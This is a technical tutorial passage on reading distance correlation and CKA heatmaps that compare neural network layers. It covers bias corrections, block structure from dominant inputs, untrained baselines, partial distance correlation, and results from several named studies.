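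The same test works on a distance correlation map, but the ordinary score can create a false diagonal. Its small-sample bias raises the scores of layers with many effective directions. If those layers are at the same end of both networks, the diagonal will be brighter on average even when the networks are unrelated.

For example, two unrelated networks might each have an early layer with 50 effective directions and a late layer with 450. With 1,000 probe inputs, the earlier approximation gives an expected dCor² of 0.17 for the two early layers, 0.64 for the two late layers and 0.33 for each early-late pair. The diagonal averages 0.40 and the other cells average 0.33, even though the networks are unrelated.

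A block bootstrap doesn't remove this bias, since it scrambles the cells after calculating the scores. A safer procedure is to:

1. Draw the map with bias-corrected dCor².
2. Calculate the difference between the averages inside and outside the band.
3. Run the block bootstrap with two block sizes.
4. Shuffle the inputs of one network, with the same new order in all its layers, then redraw the map and recalculate the difference. Over many shuffles, the difference should average about zero.

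When the networks differ greatly in depth, a narrower band gives a more demanding test. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, place layers on a scale from 0 for the first to 1 for the last. On that scale, we could define the band as

|(i − 1)/(n − 1) − (j − 1)/(m − 1)| ≤ 0.1

The band around the diagonal covers roughly a fifth of a large map, whatever the number of layers. The researcher should choose its width before looking at the scores.

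### When the score decides whether a diagonal appears

Shah and Khosla tested several methods on the same activations from six pairs of Llama and Qwen models, averaged over all tokens in each of 2,552 prompts. When they chose each layer's best match separately, three methods showed no clear order of layers: representational similarity analysis, linear prediction, and optimal transport. Representational similarity analysis is the closest of the three to distance correlation because it correlates distance matrices. Optimal transport matches neurons and can divide one neuron between several partners.

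Matching all the layers jointly produced a diagonal. This method requires every layer to receive an equal share of the matching, so one layer cannot be the best match for all the others. The score is 1 minus the matches' average distance from the diagonal, measured on the scale from 0 to 1. Random matches would score about two thirds. Joint matching scored between 0.83 and 0.96 on the six pairs, while separate matching with optimal transport scored between 0.59 and 0.93.

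The joint method imposes no order on the layers, so its diagonal reflects a real pattern in the scores. But the pattern was faint, since assigning the layers at random lowered the correlation between real and predicted activations by only 0.009 to 0.048. The joint method also gives every layer a partner, even layers with no good match.

Allowing rotations did not solve the problem with matching each layer separately. On ten pairs of image models, the best matches scored exactly 0.50 every time, the same score that would result if every layer matched the other network's first layer, or if every layer matched its last. A column that is bright throughout can produce this result, and it is easy to see on a heatmap but not in a list of best matches.

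CKA was also a poor guide to matching layers in the study by Sudakov and colleagues. They replaced their learned layer weights with weights calculated from CKA, then predicted one model's activations from another's. For models of similar size, the true activation was nearest to the prediction in 54% of cases, compared with 73% when they matched layers at the same relative depth. CKA did worse than depth matching for models of different sizes too. One possible reason is that its scores were too similar to favour the right layers strongly.

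These results don't directly contradict those of Wolfram and Schein, who used different texts and only the last token. Averaging over tokens may hide a diagonal if one token has extreme activations. Gahtan and colleagues found that activations at the first position in Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 310 times the usual size. If a token has almost the same huge activations in every text, the average can depend heavily on text length.

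*Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) describes matching layer k of one model with layer k of another as not meaningful, because the middle layers of four transformers look different in two-dimensional projections. This is a reasonable objection to matching by layer number, but the projections don't test whether layers match at the same relative depth.

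The type of score could also explain part of the disagreement. Gröger and colleagues found that image and language models agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but found no comparable agreement on the distances between them. Wolfram and Schein's score uses only which inputs are neighbours, whereas distance correlation uses every distance and gives large ones more influence. The diagonals Wolfram and Schein found are therefore a reason to look for one in a distance correlation map of the same models, but that map may not have one.

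## Reading blocks, stripes and edges away from the diagonal

Away from the diagonal, neighbouring cells in a heatmap often form large blocks, stripes or dark edges. These patterns can reflect how the networks process their inputs, but they can also come from a few unusual inputs, the design of the networks or the choice of measurement points.

### The first distance correlation heatmaps

Zhen and colleagues published the main distance correlation heatmaps of layers in 2022. They compared three ResNets with ViT-Base, an image transformer, which they measured at 63 points. They used networks that others had already trained on ImageNet.

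In the heatmap comparing the transformer's layers with each other, the layers formed small blocks, and even early and late blocks were fairly similar. Most of the ResNets had a few large blocks of more than 30 layers each, and their last few layers had little in common with the early ones. A 50-layer ResNet has room for only one block of that size, so only deeper networks can have several.

In the maps comparing the transformer with the ResNets, similarity was high in the first sixth of the layers. After that it spread over many pairs of layers, and the last few layers were the least alike.

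Zhen and colleagues call this reading qualitative. They give no average score for any region, no rule for where a block begins and ends, and no permutation baseline. They also used one trained network per design, so the maps can't show how much the patterns vary between seeds.

Zhen and colleagues define both the ordinary score and the corrected, U-centred one, but they don't say in the paper or its supplement which they used for the heatmaps, or with what batch size. Elsewhere in the paper they report scores of only 0.019 to 0.046 between image features and class names. Scores that low are hard to get from the ordinary formula on small batches, so they probably used the corrected one there, but they may not have used it for the heatmaps.

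If early layers have more effective directions than late ones, the ordinary distance correlation formula's bias on small batches will make the early corner of the heatmap bright and the late corner darker, whatever the networks have learned.

### A uniformly bright map

If a whole map is bright, the networks may barely rearrange the inputs from one layer to the next. This is likely in networks with skip connections, which carry the activations past each block, so the block only has to compute a change to them.

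To see the effect on the score, let X be the centred activation table at one layer, and let S be the sum of everything that the following blocks add. The later layer's table is X + S, and its table of dot products is

(X + S)(X + S)ᵀ = XXᵀ + (XSᵀ + SXᵀ) + SSᵀ

Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between this table and XXᵀ, with each treated as one long list of numbers. Let r be the size of the difference between the two tables, relative to the size of XXᵀ, and let ψ be the angle between that difference and XXᵀ. When r is small,

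1 − CKA ≈ ½ r² sin²ψ

Small changes barely affect CKA because the drop depends on the square of the change's relative size. A 10% change at right angles to the original table lowers CKA by 0.005, and a 20% change lowers it by about 0.02. A change in the same direction as the original table only rescales it and has no effect on CKA.

The same formula holds for dCor², which is the cosine of the angle between two centred distance matrices. Small additions also make only small changes to the distances. If the blocks add sₖ to input k and sₗ to input l, the distance between the two inputs changes by at most ‖sₖ − sₗ‖, by the triangle inequality. The value of r usually differs between the two scores, but both scores stay close to 1 while the additions are small.

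Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that CKA maps of image transformers were much more uniform than those of ResNets, with high similarity between early and late layers. To test the role of skip connections, they trained transformers without them in one block. The map split at that block, with little similarity between the layers before it and those after it. Accuracy fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network.

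The brightness of a transformer's map therefore comes partly from the transformer's design, even when there is no small-sample bias and no single property dominates the inputs. A map of what each block adds better shows whether the blocks do similar work.

### Large blocks

Skip connections don't fully explain the large blocks in ResNet maps, because Zhen and colleagues measured the outputs of individual convolutional layers, not the running sums that skip connections preserve. The blocks may partly come from ResNet's division into stages with different grid sizes. One stage of the 152-layer version contains 108 convolutional layers.

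Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, studied blocks using linear CKA. They trained ResNets with 14 to 164 layers, some of them ten times the usual width, on the small photographs in CIFAR-10, using ten seeds for each design. The smaller networks had no large block, but one appeared as the networks became deeper or wider. It also appeared in smaller networks when they were trained on less data, which suggests that the block depends on a network's size relative to its training data. Wide networks without skip connections had blocks too.

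A large block can be a sign of redundant layers. In one network with such a block, simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations hardly improved from one end of the block to the other. Removing parts of the network's middle stage, where the block lay, had little effect on accuracy.

Inside the block, the layers shared one direction that accounted for most of the variation in their activations. When Nguyen and colleagues removed it from every layer, the block almost disappeared. When one direction dominates, linear CKA approaches the squared cosine between the two layers' leading principal components. Distance correlation behaves similarly. If tₖ is the position of input k along the dominant direction, the distance between inputs k and l is close to |tₖ − tₗ|, so one number per input determines nearly the whole distance matrix.

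In a second paper, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), the same three researchers traced the dominant direction to a small group of images. In a 164-layer ResNet, most test images had small values along it, but some had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These images had blue backgrounds in a network trained with one seed and white backgrounds in a network trained with another. Plain blue images produced even larger activations in the first network but much smaller ones in the second.

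Removing the 10% of test images with the largest values eliminated the block in all three training runs examined, and in one run removing 1% was enough. The block depended on how the layers treat a minority of images with one kind of background, rather than on how they treat images in general.

These dominant images also affect maps that compare two networks. When Nguyen and colleagues compared networks trained from different seeds, each network had a bright block in its own map, but the blocks from different networks were highly dissimilar. A dark rectangle between two networks can therefore mean that different images dominate each one. The networks may still represent the remaining images similarly, which is worth testing separately.

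A block can also keep its shape while the representations behind it change. In a 110-layer ResNet trained for 300 epochs, the heatmap comparing the network's layers with one another changed little after epoch 20, but the dominant images and the underlying representations took much longer to settle.

Networks can perform well without blocks. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever one direction accounted for more than 20% of a layer's variation. The blocks disappeared, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, for example from 74.1% to 75.1% for a 218-layer network on the hundred-class dataset CIFAR-100. Varying the colours of the training images also weakened the blocks.

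This research concerns large networks trained on small image collections, and Nguyen and colleagues say language models need separate study. They didn't test Zhen and colleagues' networks, so nobody has shown that dominant images cause the blocks in those networks' distance correlation maps.

### Do unsquared distances reduce the problem?

Because distance correlation doesn't square the distances, it should be less sensitive to extreme inputs than linear CKA. Leyder, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2024), in *Is Distance Correlation Robust?*, found that this is true in one sense but not another.

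The influence function measures the effect of a vanishingly small share of contaminated data. This effect is bounded for unsquared distances, however far away the contamination lies, but can be unbounded for any higher power of distance.

The breakdown value is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace to make the result useless. For distance correlation on n inputs it is 1/n, because a single input that is far enough from the others in both layers brings the score arbitrarily close to 1, even if the layers are otherwise independent.

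Both results are correct because the effect of one extreme input depends on both its distance from the rest and the sample size. In a sample of n inputs, an input at distance s from the rest contributes about 4s²/n² to dVar². This contribution becomes negligible as n grows with s fixed, but it dominates if s is large enough for a given n.

The table shows approximate scores for two neurons that are unrelated except that the same inputs are extreme in both. Their activations on the other inputs follow a normal distribution, and distances are in standard deviations. The scores assume a large sample and exclude small-sample bias.

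| Share of extreme inputs | Their distance from the rest | dCor² | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 30 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Unsquared distances help a lot when one input in a thousand is extreme, but not when one in ten is. Nguyen and colleagues' networks span much of this range. In random batches of 128 images, they counted 14 dominant images for a wide network and 2 for a deep one. Distance correlation might therefore weaken the deep network's block more than the wide one's.

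Nguyen and colleagues also redrew their maps with other versions of CKA, including one with a Gaussian kernel based on distance. The blocks were strongest with linear CKA, but removing the dominant images eliminated them in every version where they appeared. The team didn't test the kernel that gives distance correlation.

The bias-corrected score is less sensitive to a single extreme input than the ordinary score. Suppose input 1 is at distance s from every other input. In the ordinary calculation, nearly all its influence comes from its diagonal cell, which is about −2s after centring. U-centring discards the diagonal. It also removes any pattern in which each distance is the sum of two numbers, one for each input in the pair. Here those numbers are s for input 1 and zero for every other input. Two or more extreme inputs that lie close together don't fit this pattern, so their effect remains.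 Nguyen and colleagues used a bias-corrected form of CKA throughout and still found blocks.

Leyder and colleagues propose transforming each variable with a bounded function before computing distances. The function must give different outputs for different inputs, so that a population score of zero still implies independence. This works well for single variables, but applying it to each neuron in a layer would make the score change when the layer is rotated.

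### Changing the map without changing the answers

Extreme inputs can also lower a score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a layer with a copy of itself in which some inputs had moved a distance c in one direction. Let ρ be the share of inputs that stay in place, up to one half, and let D be the layer's effective number of directions. With the activations centred, they proved that as c grows, linear CKA approaches

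(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (‖mean of the inputs that stay‖² / mean of ‖x‖²) × √D

If the next layer's weights are at right angles to the direction in which its input moves, its output stays the same.

A single input can produce a low score, because the formula also covers the case where all the inputs but one move together. With 10,000 inputs, D = 50 and one input of typical length, the limit is about 0.0007.

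Davari and colleagues showed this with the last hidden layer of an image classifier, using 10,000 training images. They moved one class of images in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and the altered layer soon fell to almost zero, although the same linear classifier still sorted both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving a single image also lowered CKA, but the image had to move much farther.

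Distance correlation has a similar limit. When c is large, the altered layer's distance matrix shows little except which inputs moved. The limit of dCor² is

ρ(1 − ρ)(2b − w₁ − w₂) / √dVar²(X)

where b is the original layer's average distance between the inputs that move and those that stay, and w₁ and w₂ are the average distances within the two groups. The score ends up low unless the two groups were already far apart in the original layer.

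In one test, Davari and colleagues placed 20,000 artificial points in two neighbouring 1,000-dimensional cubes, then moved one cube away from the other without changing the arrangement within either. Linear CKA and CKA with a wide Gaussian kernel both fell below 0.2. The two formulas give a limit of about 0.11 for both linear CKA and dCor², so using unsquared distances barely helps when half the points move. It does help when only one input moves, because the distance at which that input outweighs the others grows in proportion to n for distance correlation, but only in proportion to √n for linear CKA.

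Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce chosen CKA maps while keeping their original outputs. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%. This fell to 85.5% after training to make all its layers look alike, and to 85.4% after training to make them look different. Other versions had maps resembling a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. The researchers also removed the large block from the maps of wide networks, which changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. In the network trained to make its layers look alike, they found that training had moved part of one class far away from the other images.

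These maps came from deliberate optimisation, so they don't show that ordinary training produces such misleading patterns. Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes they studied may not arise in many applications, but they advise more caution with downloaded models, whose training may be unknown. Their results still show that a striking block is weak evidence about what a network can do, because a network with nearly the same accuracy can have a very different map.

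### Bright and dark stripes

A bright row means one layer resembles most layers of the other network. This can happen when the layer arranges inputs by a simple property, such as overall brightness, that remains visible throughout the other network. A dark row can mean that the layer responds strongly to a few inputs that are not extreme in any other layer.

Small-sample bias also creates stripes, because a layer with many effective directions brightens its entire row. With 1,000 probe inputs, the row for a layer with 450 effective directions would be about twice as bright in every column as the row for a layer with 50. If the stripe fades in a map of the bias-corrected score, the bias probably caused it.

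Regularly spaced stripes usually come from the choice of measurement points. The 2020 maps by Nguyen and colleagues have a checkerboard pattern because they include points both inside the residual blocks and after the skip connections. The points after the skip connections are more similar to one another than to those inside the blocks. Zhen and colleagues also mixed different kinds of points in the transformer, which could explain some of the small blocks in its map. Drawing a separate map for each kind of point removes the checkerboard pattern.

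### Bright bands off the diagonal

A bright band away from the diagonal suggests that two networks arrange inputs similarly at different relative depths. Raghu and colleagues found such a band when they compared image transformers with a ResNet using CKA.

| ResNet layers | Most similar transformer layers |
|---|---|
| First half | About the first quarter |
| Second half | About the next third |
| None | The final third, roughly |

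One interpretation is that the transformer needs fewer layers for early processing. Its attention steps can combine information from distant parts of an image straight away, whereas a convolutional layer combines information only within small areas.

Raghu and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the transformer's first block. Each attention step has several parallel parts, called heads. Some heads draw mostly on nearby patches and others on the whole image. The heads that used nearby patches were most similar to the early ResNet layers, and similarity fell steadily as heads drew on more distant patches. This supports the idea that access to the whole image makes the early layers different, but it doesn't prove that it causes the band.

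Unevenly spaced measurement points can also move a band, so a fair test is to redraw the map with one point per block.

The distance correlation maps from Zhen and colleagues don't clearly reproduce this band. The researchers found high similarity in the first sixth of the layers and then a broad spread. The two studies differ in similarity score, training data and measurement points, so we can't attribute the disagreement to distance correlation alone.

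### Bright early layers and dark last layers

Early layers are close to the input, so they can look alike without having learned the same things. Davari and colleagues compared three copies of an image classifier, one trained on correct labels, one trained on random labels and one left untrained. CKA between the correctly trained copy and each of the other two was fairly high in the early layers, but the image filters in those layers looked completely different. The bright first sixth of Zhen and colleagues' maps may have a similar explanation.

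Dark last layers may mean that the networks compute their final outputs differently. Another possible cause in image transformers is the class token, an extra list of activations that many of these models use to produce the final answer. Raghu and colleagues suggest that the last third of the transformer differs from the ResNet because those layers mainly process this token. They found that skip connections mostly preserve the class token in the first half of the network and the image patches in the second half.

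Flattening a layer's activations gives the class token little weight in the comparison. ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches usually divides an image into 196 patches, so the class token supplies only 1 in 197 of the activations. If these are similar in size to the patch activations, they contribute about 0.5% of the squared distance between two images. Two networks could therefore have a dark cell even if they agree closely in the activations that determine the answer. Comparing the class token alone with the ResNet's pooled final activations would test for this.

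The ResNet axis ends with the class scores, but Zhen and colleagues don't mention any in describing the transformer's 63 points. The last ResNet layer may therefore have no direct counterpart on the map.

### Three checks

The first check is to remove the extreme inputs. For a layer inside the pattern, this means ranking the inputs by their distance from the layer's average activation, then redrawing the map without the top 1% and again without the top 10%. A map of two networks needs a ranking for each network, and the check removes inputs at the top of either. Removing the same number of random inputs provides a control. If removing the extreme inputs changes the pattern but removing random ones doesn't, the next step is to see what the extreme inputs have in common, since a shared background may be a real finding about the network.

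The second check is to subtract the first principal component of each layer from its activations and redraw the map. Nguyen and colleagues found that this nearly eliminated the blocks in large networks but made little difference to the maps of small ones. A block that disappears depends on that one component, but it isn't necessarily an artefact, because the component may contain useful information, such as the difference between animals and vehicles.

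The third check is to redraw the map with a second sample that shares no inputs with the first. A new sample from the same source will reveal a pattern that depends on one or two odd inputs, but not one that depends on white backgrounds if they are equally common in both samples. A sample from another source is therefore useful as well. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues found that blocks remained when they used distorted CIFAR-10 images or photographs of other kinds of object, but microscope images of tissue gave very different maps.

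## Separating what networks share from what the inputs impose

Both networks in a heatmap receive the same probe inputs, so their layers can have a high distance correlation even if the networks learned nothing in common. For example, two photographs of snow have similar pixel values, and most networks will represent them similarly in their first layers, whatever they have learned.

It is more useful to ask how far two layers agree beyond what the inputs alone would produce than whether they are related at all. Two layers that depend on the same inputs are almost never independent, so the guarantee that a distance correlation of zero means independence doesn't help here. A permutation baseline doesn't isolate the extra agreement either. Gröger and colleagues define its reference point as no relationship at all, and shuffling removes the agreement that comes from the inputs together with any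 that comes from training.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

An untrained layer can preserve most of the arrangement of its inputs. Suppose a layer has p neurons, and each adds up the pixels using random weights from a normal distribution with variance σ². If uₖ is the list of pixel values for input k, the distance between two inputs in that layer is

‖xₖ − xₗ‖ ≈ σ√p ‖uₖ − uₗ‖

For a layer of p neurons, the typical error is about 1/√(2p) of the distance, or 1.1% with 4,096 neurons, so all the distances are nearly the same multiple of the pixel distances. Two such layers with different random weights will therefore have a distance correlation close to 1, even though neither has been trained.

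The effect requires structured inputs. Random inputs are all about equally far apart, so their distances have little structure for a network to preserve. This is probably why Gröger and colleagues' random networks did not represent them similarly.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui and colleagues made two random networks by adding different random noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. On 20 photographs from CIFAR-10, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, while those of the original network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of only 0.95. With so few photographs, small-sample bias may have raised both scores, but a reader who saw only the 0.95 could easily mistake it for evidence of shared learning.

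Agreement between untrained networks extends beyond their first layers. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) searches the last hidden layers of untrained networks of 79 designs for dimensions that recur across networks. The untrained networks shared dimensions far more than chance would predict, but these differed strongly from the dimensions that trained networks share. The difference between a trained pair's score and an untrained pair's score is therefore hard to interpret, since the two scores may reflect agreement about different things. Showing the trained and untrained heatmaps side by side is safer.

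Normalisation can change how a trained network compares with an untrained baseline. In one set of brain scans, an untrained network appeared to match the first visual area of the cortex better than a trained network did. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) traces this result to a normalisation convention. Without the usual normalisation, both distance matrices mostly reflected how strongly each image drove the overall response, especially for the untrained network. In a second dataset, with eight people and its standard normalisation, the untrained network never matched this area better than the trained one.

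The same problem could affect a heatmap. Scaling each input's activations to length 1 before measuring distances would show whether overall response strength accounts for a bright cell. Batch normalisation rescales neurons using averages collected during training, so a network that uses it can serve as a baseline only after those averages have been collected on real inputs.

### Partial distance correlation

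Another approach is to remove the input distances from both layers before comparing them. Székely and Rizzo designed partial distance correlation for this kind of adjustment. Here X and Y are the two layers, and Z is the table whose distances are removed, such as the pixel values.

1. Compute the distance matrices of X, Y and Z.
2. U-centre all three (the centring used for the bias-corrected score) to get Ã, B̃ and C̃.
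3. Find the multiple of C̃ that best fits Ã, and subtract it. Do the same for B̃.
4. Correlate the two remainders.

Write (Ã·B̃) for the sum of the products of matching cells, divided by n(n − 3). The remainder for layer X is

P(X) = Ã − [(Ã·C̃) / (C̃·C̃)] C̃

and the partial distance correlation is

pdCor(X, Y; Z) = (P(X)·P(Y)) / √[(P(X)·P(X)) (P(Y)·P(Y))]

There is a shortcut that avoids computing the remainders. If R stands for the bias-corrected dCor² of each pair, then

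pdCor(X, Y; Z) = (R_XY − R_XZ R_YZ) / √[(1 − R_XZ²)(1 − R_YZ²)]

The result lies between −1 and 1 and is comparable to dCor², not dCor. Suppose the score is 0.7 between two layers and 0.8 between each layer and the pixels. The partial score is then (0.7 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.17, so most of the layers' agreement follows from the pixels. If the score between the layers were 0.6, the partial score would be −0.11.

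Partial scores become unstable when both layers are very similar to the input. If each layer scores 0.95 with the pixels, raising their score with each other from 0.92 to 0.95 raises the partial score from 0.18 to 0.49. The correction matters most in early layers, where it also needs the most probe inputs.

The method needs U-centring because subtracting one ordinary double-centred matrix from another usually leaves a matrix that is not the centred distance matrix of any set of points. Székely and Rizzo prove that with U-centring the remainder is always the U-centred distance matrix of some set of n points in at most n − 2 dimensions. The remainder therefore describes an arrangement of the inputs, although there may be no group of neurons in the network that arranges them that way.

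Cui and colleagues correct CKA in a similar way, by subtracting the best-fitting multiple of the inputs' similarity table from each layer's own table. The remainder may not be a valid table of similarities, so they also remove its negative eigenvalues. In the ResNet example, the correction lowered the random pair's score from 0.99 to 0.43 and the trained pair's from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained pair then scored higher.

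They then tested whether CKA could distinguish trained networks from random ones. They compared one network trained on ImageNet with 50 trained on CIFAR-10, and made random networks by adding heavy noise to the ImageNet network's weights or shuffling them. The table shows how many of the 50 had a similarity to the ImageNet network above the upper end of the 95% interval for similarity between random networks.

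| Block of the network | CKA, against noise | CKA, against shuffled weights | Corrected CKA, against noise | Corrected CKA, against shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The result for block 3 depends entirely on how the researchers made the random networks, so one kind of untrained baseline may not be enough. In blocks 5 to 8, even the corrected score almost never distinguished the trained networks from random ones. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers really differ because the two datasets contain different kinds of object, or that the inputs' influence on those layers is too complicated to subtract in this way.

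The correction also helped with language models. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, expecting it to change most for the languages least like English. The rank correlation between a language's similarity to English and the fine-tuned model's similarity to the original was −0.36 with CKA and 0.92 with the corrected score. Four languages are a small sample, but the difference between the two correlations is large.

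### Redrawing the heatmap

Removing the inputs from a whole heatmap requires only one extra distance matrix:

```
C = U-centred distances between the raw inputs

for each layer of both networks:
    U = U-centred distances between the layer's activations
    U = U - (sum of U * C) / (sum of C * C) * C
    Z(layer) = U / sqrt(sum of U * U)

for each layer i of network 1:
    for each layer j of network 2:
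        pdCor(i, j) = sum of Z(i) * Z(j)
```

For images, the raw inputs are the pixel values after resizing. Text has no equally obvious raw distance, so the researcher has to choose a property to remove. In Wolfram and Schein's test with random strings, for example, many layers grouped the strings by their last few characters. A matrix of which strings share an ending would show how much of the heatmap's brightness came from shared endings.

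To remove the effect of class labels, one can set the distance to 0 for two inputs of the same class and 1 for any other pair. This subtracts the average gap between same-class and different-class distances, but it leaves agreement about which classes are close to each other, such as cats being nearer to dogs than to trucks. Shuffling inputs only within their classes gives a baseline that keeps this agreement as well.

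Subtracting pixel distances can leave behind similarity that doesn't come from learning. Cui and colleagues' random networks still scored 0.43 after the correction, although they shared no learning. One possible cause is that convolutional networks all combine neighbouring pixels, so they can distort the pixel distances in similar ways before any training. Drawing the corrected heatmap for untrained networks too would show how much of this agreement remains.

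The correction can also remove too much. If training leads two networks to keep part of the pixel arrangement because it is useful for the task, the correction removes this learned similarity as if the inputs had imposed it.

Inputs can even make networks look less alike than they are. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) studied inputs with symmetries, meaning changes such as rotations that leave the set of inputs as a whole unchanged. With such inputs, many representations that work equally well can have different similarity tables, so a network's table could drift during training. They found the same effects in networks trained on images, where the symmetry was not obvious. Neither partial distance correlation nor an untrained baseline corrects for this.

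### What a partial score of zero means

Székely and Rizzo show that a partial score of zero neither implies nor follows from conditional independence, where two variables are independent once we know the third.

In their first example, Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ are independent normal variables, with X = Z₁ + Z₃, Y = Z₂ + Z₃ and Z = Z₃. Once we know Z, learning X reveals nothing more about Y. Yet dCor² is 0.2062 between X and Y and 0.4319 between each of them and Z, which gives

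pdCor = (0.2062 − 0.4319²) / (1 − 0.4319²) = 0.0242

In the other example, X, Y and Z are normal variables with a partial score of exactly zero, but X and Y have a partial correlation of −0.025 given Z, so they are not conditionally independent.

These discrepancies are small, but they can produce false positives in a significance test. Kontemeniotis and colleagues simulated unrelated variables X and Y and added the same third variable, Z, to both. A test at the 5% level should have found a remaining relation between X and Y in 5% of trials. For most of the distributions they tried, it did so in 14–20% of trials with 50 observations and in 56–65% with 10,000. They also simulated the reverse case, in which X and Y are unrelated until we know Z. The test detected that relation in only about 5% of trials, no more often than by chance.

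Partial distance correlation is useful for comparing neural networks because it measures whether the distances in two layers depart from the pixel distances in the same way. Conditional independence would be the wrong goal because the input fixes each layer's activations. Any two layers are therefore conditionally independent given the input, even two identical copies of one layer. The partial distance correlation of those copies is 1, unless the pixel distances already account for everything in the layer. The size of the score is more informative than a p-value, which adds little.

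### Removing one network from another

The third table can also come from another network. Zhen and colleagues compared the last hidden layers of image classifiers with the names of the classes, using images from ImageNet's validation set, then measured the similarity that remained after removing a second classifier's contribution. They used BERT, a language model, to turn the class names into numbers. The usual one-hot labels, which give each class its own column of 0s and 1s, would make a cat as different from a dog as from an aeroplane.

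Their paper gives the four scores for each pair of networks. The last column below shows how similar the two are, as estimated from those scores.

| Networks A and B | A with names | B with names | A after removing B | B after removing A | Estimated dCor² between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT and ResNet-18 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.007 | 0.45 |
| ViT and ResNet-50 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.5 |
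| ViT and ResNet-152 | 0.044 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.009 | 0.25 |
| Large ViT and ViT | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.003 | 0.5 |

The vision transformer keeps most of its score after ResNet-18 is removed, but ResNet-18 loses most of its score when the transformer is removed. Zhen and colleagues conclude that the transformer contains the most information about the classes.

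The arithmetic makes this result less striking. When the scores with the class names are this small, the partial formula reduces to

A after removing B ≈ (a − rb) / √(1 − r²)

where a and b are the networks' original scores and r is the dCor² between the networks. If a is larger than b, then a − rb is always larger than b − ra. The network that starts ahead must therefore finish ahead, and what the removal adds is information about the overlap. The two transformers overlap most, which is why each loses more than half its score when the other is removed.

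A more accurate network does not always have a higher score. ResNet-152 classifies 82.5% of the images correctly and ResNet-50 79.0%, but ResNet-50 has the higher score with the class names and keeps ten times as much after the removal. Zhen and colleagues speculate that the deeper network concentrates on local details that overwhelm the linguistic information, or that it doesn't need that information. They used one pretrained network of each design, so a difference in training could also explain the result.

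All these scores are tiny. If they are squared distance correlations, as the paper's notation suggests, a score of 0.042 means that the class names account for less than 0.2% of the variation in the transformer's centred distances, and a score of 0.007 means about 0.005%. A network's original score should not depend on which network it is compared with, yet ResNet-18's varies between 0.024 and 0.027 across the full set of comparisons. ResNet-152's remaining score of 0.003 is no larger than this variation. The paper reports no error ranges and no scores for untrained networks.

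A low score means that the distances between images in the network have little in common with the distances between words in BERT. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for the bird called a crane and the machine called a crane. Keeping their images far apart helps a network classify them correctly, even though the classes share a name. A network that classifies 82.5% of images correctly must have plenty of information about the classes, even if its score is low.

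### Comparing students with and without a teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Adhane, Dehshibi and colleagues used both ordinary and partial distance correlation to study what the student gains in *On Explaining Knowledge Distillation* (2024). Their main experiment used ResNet-50 for both roles, so the teacher also served as a baseline for what the same design learns from the data alone. They tried three kinds of distillation, in which the student imitated the teacher's answers, its attention patterns or its internal activations.

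They measured the distance correlation between student and teacher at four depths. They also measured what they call relevance, which is each network's distance correlation with BERT's embeddings of the class names. To find what was unique to one network, they subtracted the other's U-centred distances, as in partial distance correlation, and used the remainder to highlight regions of each image. They then blurred the rest of the image and measured relevance again.

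The student and teacher were more alike in deep layers than in early ones. Across two datasets, three kinds of distillation and four depths, the student's layers had higher relevance scores than the teacher's in 23 of 24 comparisons. On photographs of cats and dogs, the largest gap was in the deepest layer of a student that had imitated internal activations, which scored 0.095 against the teacher's 0.014. For the unique regions, the student scored higher in 21 of 24 comparisons.

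In a second experiment, a ResNet-101 was distilled into a much smaller ResNet-18. The distilled ResNet-18 scored below an ordinary one at all four depths, for example 0.0052 against 0.0063 in the deepest layer. When the ResNet-101 was first distilled into a ResNet-50, which was then distilled into the ResNet-18, the ResNet-18 scored 0.0082. Adhane and colleagues conclude that a large gap in size hinders distillation and that an intermediate teacher helps.

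The direction of these results is fairly consistent, but it is less clear what they measure. The unique regions differ between student and teacher, so the two relevance scores come from differently blurred images. A higher score may reflect better highlighting instead of better features. For cats and dogs, BERT also adds nothing, because two classes have only one distance between their names, and any other encoding of them would give the same distance correlation.

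### Rebuilding the inputs

Partial distance correlation can only remove the effect of a property that someone has turned into a distance matrix. It doesn't help when two networks rely on different features that usually occur together. Suppose one network recognises cats by their ears and another by their tails. Most photographs of cats show both, so the two networks will arrange the photographs similarly, and removing the effect of pixel distances won't reveal that they use different features.

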